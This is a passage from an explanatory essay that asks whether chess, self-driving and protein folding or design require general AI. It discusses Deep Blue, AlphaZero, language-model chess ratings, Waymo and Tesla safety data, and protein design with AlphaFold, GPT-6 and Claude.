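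The designers said in their slides that speed was secondary to fitting every evaluation term from the chess books onto one chip, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) also credit the win to a database of grandmaster games and to search extensions, which follow critical lines more deeply than others.

Davis argued that Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to work out where Deep Blue was weak. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* describes how IBM then made it possible to adjust the machine's evaluation function between games. In the 1997 match, IBM's team could therefore step back as Kasparov had, but Deep Blue still could not learn from its opponent on its own.

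### Why Deep Blue could not translate a sentence

Suppose an engineer wanted to use Deep Blue to translate "The bank was steep" into French. Each part fails for its own reason:

1. The move generator holds the rules for six kinds of piece on 64 squares, which are useless for producing French. If the engineer replaced moves with a choice among 50,000 words, there would be about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 words. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, observed that chess programs depend on the limited branching of the move tree.
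2. Minimax and its pruning rule assume an opponent who picks the reply that hurts most. A translator has no opponent, so no reply can rule out a candidate sentence.
3. The evaluation function scores things like material and the safety of the king. To translate this sentence, it would have to prefer *rive*, the side of a river, to *banque*, which keeps money. That takes knowledge of rivers, money and steepness.
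4. The rules of chess define checkmate, so the search can recognise a win when it reaches one. No rule states when a translation is right.

Only the idea of generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best remains useful in translation, and the engineer would have to rebuild all the parts. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) likewise notes that some algorithms from computer chess have succeeded elsewhere, but the engines themselves cannot generalize.

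Deep Blue could not talk about chess, even to answer questions covered in a child's first lesson. Davis points out that it could not answer if asked whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is.

### AlphaZero and the difference between a general method and a general system

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learns to evaluate positions instead of using an evaluation written by experts. It starts with only the rules and an untrained neural network. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. AlphaZero plays against itself, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's outputs to focus on promising lines. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.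 The improved network makes later searches better, and the cycle repeats.

Search and neural networks had both surprised specialists. Plaat, who wrote game-playing programs as a student, recalls that researchers of that generation learned to try every move, because a harmless-looking move can set up a strong attack, and that most considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) recounts that AlphaZero, which used a neural network, overtook the best engines that relied on handwritten evaluation, and that Stockfish later adopted a neural network too.

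DeepMind applied the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each. A learning method is general if it can produce a good system for each of many different tasks. A system is general only if it is also good at many tasks besides the one it was trained on. AlphaZero's method covers three games, but the system trained on chess cannot make a legal move in Go, because its input is an 8 × 8 board and its output is a list of chess moves.

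Press reports of one program mastering three games blur this distinction, which matters for work. An employer with three different tasks could use a general method to train three specialist programs, if someone set up each round of training. A general system could take on the second and third tasks itself. A machine that noticed a new task, built a practice environment for it and ran L without help would be much closer to general AI, but people did those steps for AlphaZero.

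Learning through self-play requires exact rules, so that the program can simulate millions of games, and an indisputable result at the end of each game. Few office tasks have exact rules or indisputable results.

### How well general-purpose models play

In the Elo system, players' ratings predict their results against each other. A player rated R is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)) per game against a player rated S, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9% of the points.

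Many language models played chess badly in 2025. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 of them play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves at any time. Models trained to reason before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the rest won less than 1%. The non-reasoning models lost 72% of their games because they failed to give a valid instruction. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium setting. At its low setting, it earned a rating of 758 against a chess engine, a little above the average player on the website Chess.com.

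The best models have since improved a great deal. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, from the independent leaderboard ChessBenchLLM, listed these results in November 2026:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
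| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Random mover | – | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |

Gemini 4 Carbon would beat most club players, but GPT-5.5, in the lower half of the table, plays no better than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct beats it easily, although OpenAI released that model two and a half years earlier and it is far weaker for most other purposes. General-purpose models evidently don't improve at every task at the same time, and newer ones can be worse at some tasks.

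Comparisons of ratings between tests can be off by several hundred points. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of 1587 on this leaderboard and 2071 in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues. The tests use different opponents and rating scales, and Kolasani and colleagues found that results vary widely with the wording and format of the conversation. Even an adjustment of this size would not bring a language model near specialist chess programs such as Stockfish, which the chess news site Chessdom has reported passing 3700.

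Kelly (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second, while language models narrow the choice of moves by pattern recognition, as people do. This difference helps to explain the gap. These tests also generally don't let the models use a chess engine. A general-purpose model with a code interpreter could run Stockfish and play its moves, which would be the sensible approach if someone were paying for good chess.

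### Small models trained for chess

A narrower language model might do better than a broad one. Rosenblat (2026) argues that it often does in *When Smaller Models Win*, an article published by O'Reilly: "If you want a chess engine, you use a chess engine." For the article, Rosenblat used a Mac mini to train a language model from scratch with only 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. Guessing among 35 legal moves would succeed about 3% of the time, so the model had learned something. But the experiment is weak evidence for specialists, because the model played no games against larger models, and predicting the moves of ordinary players is different from finding good ones.

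Better evidence comes from *ChessArena* (2026), which tested 13 language models and found that none could beat an engine that imitates human amateurs. Training on chess improved an 8-billion-parameter model so much that it approached much larger ones. But C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model also trained for chess, lost all 32 of its games in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues.

Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, Queen, is about the same size and reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the large models they tested, reached 2201. Queen combines a specialist chess network, which reads the board, with a small general-purpose language model, which uses the network's internal signals to choose a move and explain it in English. When the researchers gave an early version a written list of the pieces instead of the chess network,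 it lost every game.

Queen can answer the kind of question that Deep Blue could not, such as which pieces can give check. But it explains chess less well than it plays. An AI judge scored its explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player. Playing chess well and explaining it well are separate abilities, though Hofstadter had expected them to develop together.

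### Moravec's paradox and the AI effect

People took chess for a test of general intelligence partly because they find it hard. Moravec's paradox, which LeCun illustrated with the example of calculus and cats, suggests that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether it needs general intelligence. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers already played board games well but struggled to see and move as well as a one-year-old. Deep Blue needed a person to move its pieces.

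The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is evolutionary. Seeing and walking feel easy because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how much computation they involve. People didn't evolve to play chess, so they play it slowly and with effort, and LeCun and his co-authors conclude that they play it badly. A simpler explanation is that chess has a complete set of written rules, unlike work in a kitchen. Under either explanation, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to what a machine needs to do it. The paradox also has exceptions, since many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

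Some AI researchers draw a different lesson from chess. They complain of an "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. In his 1979 book, Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a version of this complaint: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter's later reaction to Deep Blue, quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, sounds like an example of the effect: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" A passage in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* imagines that an AI could outdo Caesar and archaeologists would still dismiss it as pattern-matching on the generals in its training data.

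On the other reading, chess was never good evidence of generality, and people learned this by building Deep Blue. Suppose that in 1979 someone thought a general AI would have a 50% chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow program a 1% chance. A win would then have multiplied the odds that the winner was general by 50. Once engineers had shown how a narrow program could win, the 1% rose to about 50%, and a win no longer favoured either answer. Changing one's mind for this reason is ordinary learning rather than moving the goalposts. Davis remembers finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched when it first appeared.

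The second reading is right about Deep Blue, whose workings are public and contain nothing that would help with another task. But that doesn't justify dismissing each new system without looking at how it works or what else it can do. Hofstadter did argue that Deep Blue reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies minds, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine can do the task.

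By the same reasoning, a weaker chess player can be better evidence of generality. Gemini 4 Carbon would lose to Deep Blue, but it also translates, writes programs and discusses poetry. If its chess skill came from broad training, its rating is evidence of some breadth of ability, which Deep Blue's victory was not. The rating is much weaker evidence if Google trained the model heavily on chess.

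## Driving: whether rare situations require general understanding

Ordinary driving is fairly repetitive. The argument that it needs something close to general AI rests on rare events, which engineers call the "long tail", such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a horse loose on a slip road. Traffic laws don't cover these events the way the rules of chess cover every possible position, and no developer can list them all in advance. Human drivers get through them with common sense, meaning knowledge they picked up mostly outside driving, such as that frightened horses bolt. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this argument in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

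In 2020, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, saw "no fundamental challenges remaining" before Level 5 autonomy, which means driving anywhere without restrictions, Gizmodo Australia reported. He expected the basic functions to be ready that year, leaving a long tail of small problems to solve. By July 2021 he was less confident. In a tweet reproduced in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Didn't Realize How Hard Self-Driving Would Be*, he wrote that nothing has "more degrees of freedom than reality" and that generalized self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI".

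A narrow system will eventually drive anywhere if the long tail is a list of small problems that engineers can work through. If the list never runs out, the system needs some way to handle events unlike any in its training. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million kinds of rare event and each happens once in a billion miles. A car then encounters a rare event every 1,000 miles on average. After 100 million miles, a fleet has encountered about 100,000 rare events, but the next one still has a 90% chance of being a kind the fleet has never encountered.

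But there are far fewer kinds of response than kinds of event. A car can slow down and go round a mattress, a ladder or a dead deer without knowing what the object is. The argument that driving requires general understanding is much stronger for events in which the right response depends on what something means, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. How much understanding driving requires therefore depends on how common those events are, and on how often a car can avoid them or get help.

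### How Waymo made the task smaller

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) classify its cars as Level 4 in *Rise of the machines*. A Level 4 car can drive itself with no human driver, but only under specified conditions, such as certain places and weather.

A taxi company can avoid many rare situations by choosing where and when its driverless cars operate. Waymo started in cities with good weather, and its driverless cars stayed off freeways through 2024. A company can also decline a trip or suspend service in a storm, while a person who has to get home may have to drive anyway.

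Before Waymo opens in an area, it maps the lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights in detail. The car finds its position by comparing its sensor readings with the map. It doesn't have to work out which light controls which lane, so it can focus on things that move or have changed. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts think Waymo's safety record shows less because its cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

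The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Lidar can detect a solid object 40 metres ahead even if the software doesn't recognise it, which makes the mattress and the ladder much easier to handle.

Neural networks trained on recorded driving then predict what nearby road users will do. For example, they might give a cyclist an 80% chance of going straight on and a 20% chance of swerving around a parked van. The planning software compares possible paths for the car and chooses one that is safe and makes progress in the likely outcomes. A chess program compares moves in a similar way, but other drivers, unlike a chess opponent, are usually trying to help avoid a collision. Planning this way requires predictions of how cyclists tend to behave near parked vans, but not an understanding of why they behave that way.

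Simulation lets engineers test events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. They can replay a recorded drive with a faster cyclist, or work out what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combines real and simulated collisions from 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. The Waymo hit the vehicle in front in only one of them, a simulated collision in which the other driver cut in and immediately braked, apparently out of hostility.

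Waymo's cars get human help with some of the remaining difficulties. When a car cannot resolve a situation, it sends remote staff a question along with its camera views. They might tell it that a lane is closed or suggest a path, but the car still does its own steering and braking. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, therefore describes the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

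In California, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. If helping took two minutes each time, which is a guess, staff would spend under 60 hours a day in total on about 44,000 rides. A small amount of human judgement can therefore support a large amount of automated driving.

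This arrangement works less well when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated most dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as the law requires, but some first requested confirmation from staff. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers blocked streets.

### The safety evidence

Waymo's own researchers produced the main peer-reviewed evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and compares Waymo's crash rate per mile, for each of eleven crash types, with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Waymo had to report even a light scrape, while people often don't report real damage, so comparing the raw counts would make human drivers look safer than they are. To address this, the researchers added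 an estimate of unreported human crashes and also compared outcomes less likely to go unreported, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was 96%, for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

In its later figures, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. The benchmark on Waymo's safety page is 0.21 such crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 57 over the same distance, compared with about three for Waymo.

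Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check. They work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, though they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. They read the account of each reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. About 22% of the incidents passed this test, including the "maybe" cases. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years, but the difference varied greatly by city:

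| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure reflects only two Waymo crashes, so it is weak evidence. A more serious problem is that the comparison covers the same cities but not exactly the same driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, which suggests that its cars spent more of their time on slow streets. About half the Waymo cars in these crashes were also empty, so there were fewer occupants to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right benchmark for the driving that robotaxis replace but doesn't show how well a careful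 person can drive.

Fatal crashes are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to provide much evidence about their rate. Human drivers in the IIHS data had one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same risk would have about a one-in-three chance of having none in 50 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one.

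Together, the studies make a strong case that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do in the areas where the cars operate. They provide less evidence that the cars understand unusual situations, because a car that stops for anything strange can avoid many crashes while blocking the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have, using federal reports from all operators. In sideswipes with a vehicle going the same way, driverless cars were standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of those driverless cars may have been picking up passengers, but the difference shows why crash counts need to be read alongside figures for blocked roads, abandoned trips and requests for help.

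### Scale and failures

By September 2026 Waymo's service had reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard counts 1.5 million driverless rides that month in California alone. The twelve largest service areas add up to about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of the land in the United States, based on Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. The share of taxi rides that start there must be far higher, so a restricted service can still be a large business. Waymo added about 650 square kilometres in a single week in October, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

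Some failures fit the argument from rare events well. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the software had not detected that someone was under the car. Cruise ended its driverless service the same month. Waymo has also suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Floodwater may look like a flat road, and a driver has to judge how deep it is.

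Other failures happen in ordinary situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which learner drivers know is illegal. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In 2026 the company halted freeway trips for more than two months. Failures like these suggest that better common sense about unusual situations would not be enough.

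### Tesla's camera-based approach

Tesla tried to avoid Waymo's restrictions. Its cars rely on cameras rather than lidar and don't use maps as detailed as Waymo's, and Tesla trains its networks on video from customers' cars. Musk's reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, is that "the entire road system is designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers". People drive using mainly their eyes, so cameras must be enough for a system that interprets images as well as a human brain does, but they may not be enough for a less capable system. Lidar measures distances that a camera-based system has to infer, so Waymo's system has less to interpret.

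Customers can use Tesla's system on most American roads, but they have to watch it constantly and take over when necessary, including in the rare situations it can't handle. This requires far more human attention than Waymo's occasional remote advice.

Tesla's driverless service is much more restricted. In October 2026 it operated in six metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on low-speed routes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. Tesla planned to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside those zones. Tesla set out to make cars that could drive themselves everywhere, but it has begun its driverless service by restricting where they drive, as Waymo did.

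Tesla's safety record is still too short to compare with Waymo's. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). A fleet with the human injury-crash rate in the IIHS study, 1.49 per million miles, would have a 57% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. By October, Tesla's total had reached nearly 2 million miles, less than 1% of Waymo's.

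### Broadly trained models inside the car

Driving systems have become less narrow, which complicates the conclusion that narrow systems have solved driving within limits. A vision-language model learns from large collections of images and text, so it can apply knowledge from outside driving to a road scene. In 2024 Waymo introduced EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. Training it jointly to plan a path, detect objects and map the road improved its performance on all three, a clear case of transfer. But EMMA needed a lot of computing power, could process only a few camera frames at a time and did not use lidar.

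In December 2025 Waymo described a design for its cars that combines two components. One merges data from all the sensors so that the car can react quickly, and the other is a vision-language model trained using Gemini and then adapted to driving. Waymo illustrated the value of the second component with the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, but a sensible driver would consider turning round. According to the argument from the long tail, general knowledge will help with this kind of event.

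Tesla uses a single large network that turns camera video into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said in 2025 that the network could also produce explanations in language. Tesla has published less than Waymo about how much the system gains from training on material unrelated to driving.

Waymo did not need Gemini to start its driverless service, however much these models help now. Google released Gemini in December 2023, while the 7.14 million driverless miles studied by Kusano and colleagues ended that October. Jang summarises their findings as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A specialist system with maps, restrictions and remote advice was therefore enough for safe driverless service in parts of three cities. Adding a vision-language model doesn't make a car general AI, since the car can then interpret a burning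 vehicle but still cannot prepare a tax return.

### What would settle the case of driving anywhere

Driving within chosen limits does not require general AI, because companies have automated it without general AI. No company has yet built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can, but the obstacle may only be the cost of detailed maps, sensors that fail in snow, or a lack of customers on mountain tracks.

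In a convincing test, someone other than the developer would choose the places. The cars would drive without passengers' help on roads they had never mapped, including rural roads, in ordinary bad weather and through roadworks. Testers would count crashes, refused trips, times the cars blocked traffic and requests for remote advice, and compare the results with those of people driving the same routes for the first time. The cars would not have to be perfect, since people also turn back at floods and ask for directions. If a system with no useful ability outside driving matched the human drivers, being able to drive anywhere would not require general AI either.

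Showing that driving requires general AI is harder. Developers could train two systems on the same driving data, give only one of them broad training in images and text, and test both on kinds of rare events that neither had encountered. If more driving data stopped improving the narrow system but kept improving the broad one, that would support Musk's claim about real-world AI. But it would show only that driving benefits from broad knowledge. A system might need to know a lot about fires, floods and police officers without needing the full range of human abilities.

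## Predicting and designing proteins: a specialist system and a general-purpose model

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. After a cell builds the chain, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. An antibody, for example, binds to a virus because part of its surface fits part of the virus. Reading the sequence of amino acids is easy, but finding the shape by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years.

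Predicting the shape from the sequence would save much of that work, and drug developers want to know shapes because a drug has to fit its target. Nobody can tell the shape by looking at the sequence, and a computer can't check every possibility. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a trillion shapes a second would need about 10²⁸ years.

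People could play chess and drive before machines could, but no human can predict a protein's shape. The only alternative to a machine's prediction is to determine the shape in a laboratory. So if general AI is defined as a system with the full range of human abilities, it might still be unable to predict protein shapes.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021. It predicts a shape in four steps:

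1. It searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences in rows. If the amino acids at positions 12 and 58 tend to change together, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed to match.
2. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. A neural network updates the alignment and the table in turn, 48 times. It uses attention, a mechanism that calculates how much each piece of information should influence each of the others. Part of the network compares pairs in threes, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)
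3. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece with a position and an orientation, moves all the pieces into place, and outputs coordinates for the atoms. DeepMind's earlier version had predicted distances and left a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them.
4. It feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process three times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

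The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists had deposited about 170,000 experimentally determined structures over five decades. DeepMind then added about 350,000 of the system's more confident predictions to the training data. As in chess, the developers had a clear measure of success, because they could compare each predicted shape with the measured one.

The main test of AlphaFold 2 was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. The contest usually scores a prediction by averaging the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regarded scores of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. Its median error in the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less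 than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

AlphaFold 2 has no use outside biology. It takes a protein's sequence and related sequences and returns a set of coordinates, so it cannot explain in words why a protein matters or choose one to study. Even within biology, it works less well on proteins with few known relatives, and it usually predicts a single shape for a protein that may move between several. Like AlphaZero, it has only one skill even though it was built with a general method, in this case the attention mechanism that language models also use.

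That skill does carry over to the related task of designing proteins that bind to a target. A designer can use a structure predictor to check whether a new protein would fit its target, and discard the designs that fail. In a benchmark of 3,532 designs, of which 391 had bound their targets in the laboratory, the predictors' confidence scores helped identify those that bound. A successor, AlphaFold 3, performed best in the original comparison, though newer predictors have since overtaken it.

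### GPT-6 as a protein designer

Design reverses the problem, because the designer starts with a purpose, often binding to a particular molecule, and has to find a protein that serves it. For example, a small protein that binds to VEGF-A, a signal that makes blood vessels grow, could stop the signal from reaching a tumour. Conventional drug discovery screens millions of random compounds with success rates below 1%, according to *Latent-X* (2025), which introduces a specialist model for designing such proteins.

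On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. For one target, the immune receptor IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the receptor and the new protein might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Users can also specify positions and shapes in plain language. The models seem to draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, according to a passage quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026).

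GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind one of five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for every target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this rate with the 19% reported in the original RFdiffusion paper. RFdiffusion is a specialist model from 2023 that generates protein shapes, and its developers also used other specialist models to supply sequences and filter candidates. The two procedures were therefore similar, with GPT-6.2 taking RFdiffusion's place, but the targets and laboratories differed.

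In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the sequences of the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70%). They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 still bound (66%). These rates are much higher than the 10.9% because the models started from molecules that already worked, so they aren't comparable with it.

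OpenAI also ran computer tests on 14 kinds of protein task. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists several of the results. An unreleased research model succeeded on 43.7% of problems that require building a protein around a fixed piece of structure, compared with 27.8% for the specialist model RFdiffusion. It also slightly outperformed Proteina, another specialist, at designing proteins with a specified overall fold (18.9% to 17.1%). GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly in proteins 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L.

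These scores are weaker evidence than the laboratory results. OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the fixed-structure test. OpenAI had warned in an earlier post, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean better proteins. RFdiffusion is also an old system for this field. Newer specialist systems include RFdiffusion3 and *RFD4-Proteina* (Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA).

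The GPT-6 models are still weak at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Designing a protein can be easier because the model can choose a simple, regular shape instead of having to predict whatever shape evolution produced.

### Claude with specialist tools

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports experiments in which Anthropic had two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, run specialist design models instead of designing the proteins themselves. The researchers supplied the names of the targets, a computing budget and a written protocol. Claude researched each target, chose where on its surface the protein should bind, installed the tools, generated candidates, improved the promising ones and ranked the best 30.

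Two outside laboratories made the proteins without knowing which model had designed them. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Of the designs it ranked first, 49% bound.

The overall rates of 27% and 10.9% are a poor comparison, because some targets are much easier than others. Claude's own rate ranged from 80% on one target to zero on another. But the two studies had four targets in common:

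| Target | Binders designed by GPT-6.2 | Binders designed by Claude with specialist tools |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 8 | 54 of 90 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 49 of 90 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | At least 36 of 90 |
| TrkA | 1 | At least 14 of 90 |
| IL-17A | 18 | Not a target |

The "at least" figures count only the binders that a laboratory later tested against the mouse version of the target, so the totals may be higher. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, roughly 64, then GPT-6.2's rate on the four shared targets was about 7%, compared with at least 42% for Claude. This difference doesn't isolate the value of the tools, because the laboratories used different methods and Claude could spend heavily on selection. Its computing budget was $10,000 for a single-target campaign, or $50,000 for 14 targets at once.

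Claude also had a lot of human expertise to draw on. The protocol ran to about 16,000 words, a third of it scientific guidance, and required Claude to try seven particular methods of generating shapes. Claude still made real choices within those limits, and the tested designs came from 24 combinations of tools. But its judgement about which designs would bind seems to have added little. Claude's rankings had an average precision of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for rankings based on the specialist predictors' scores and 0.35 for a random order. Average precision is higher when a ranking puts more binders near the top.

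Claude also inherited the specialist predictors' errors. None of its 90 designs bound a bacterial protein called MBP, but only laboratory tests could show this, because the predictors had rated the designs almost as highly as those for targets where Claude succeeded.

It is harder to say how Claude compares with human experts who use the same tools. On RBX1, a target from an open design competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, against 9 of 245 competition entries. When a laboratory measured both on the same plate, Claude's best design bound about eleven times more tightly than the winning entry. But the competition was open to non-experts, and Claude's reading list included its results. Shanehsazzadeh ran no matching campaign by experts and doesn't claim that Claude would beat them. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can do much of the skilled work of running specialist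 systems, in one or two days and without human help on the design decisions.

### Folding proteins and laundry

The slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not fold laundry is based on a more careful prediction. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to do both will not match a specialist at protein folding "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each problem to a dedicated part of the network. They reason that specialists win when resources are limited.

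Read literally, the prediction has held so far, because protein folding means predicting a structure from a sequence, and GPT-6 models are weak at that. These experiments did not test the models on laundry, but the models do write contracts and computer programs, which are as unrelated to biology as laundry is.

Protein design is harder to reconcile with the prediction. OpenAI's research model beat at least two specialist systems in computer tests, though these weren't the newest. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that the model must have developed specialised parts, and they may be right. But they could say the same whenever a broad model does well, so this exception makes the prediction hard to refute unless someone says beforehand what would count as internal specialisation.

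How a model acquired the skill also affects what its success shows. OpenAI had previously built GPT-4b micro, a small model related to its language models and trained specially on proteins. It is a compromise between a specialist and a general-purpose model, so its skill is weak evidence of what broad training alone can do. GPT-6's ability would be a striking case of transfer if it came mainly from general knowledge of science and code, but closer to a specialist inside the same product if it came from heavy training on protein data.

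Claude's results better fit another part of the same paper, where Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialists and combining them where necessary, with engineers designing the coordination. In Anthropic's experiment, people wrote the protocol, but a general-purpose model did most of the coordinating. The specialists and the general-purpose model therefore complemented each other, which people tend to overlook when they argue about which kind folds proteins better.

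### Which arrangement the evidence supports

There are three ways the relationship could develop, and the evidence differs by task:

- **The specialist stays ahead.** This describes structure prediction at present. AlphaFold and its successors have a large advantage over GPT-6 models, and people who need a structure have no reason to ask a language model to work one out unaided.
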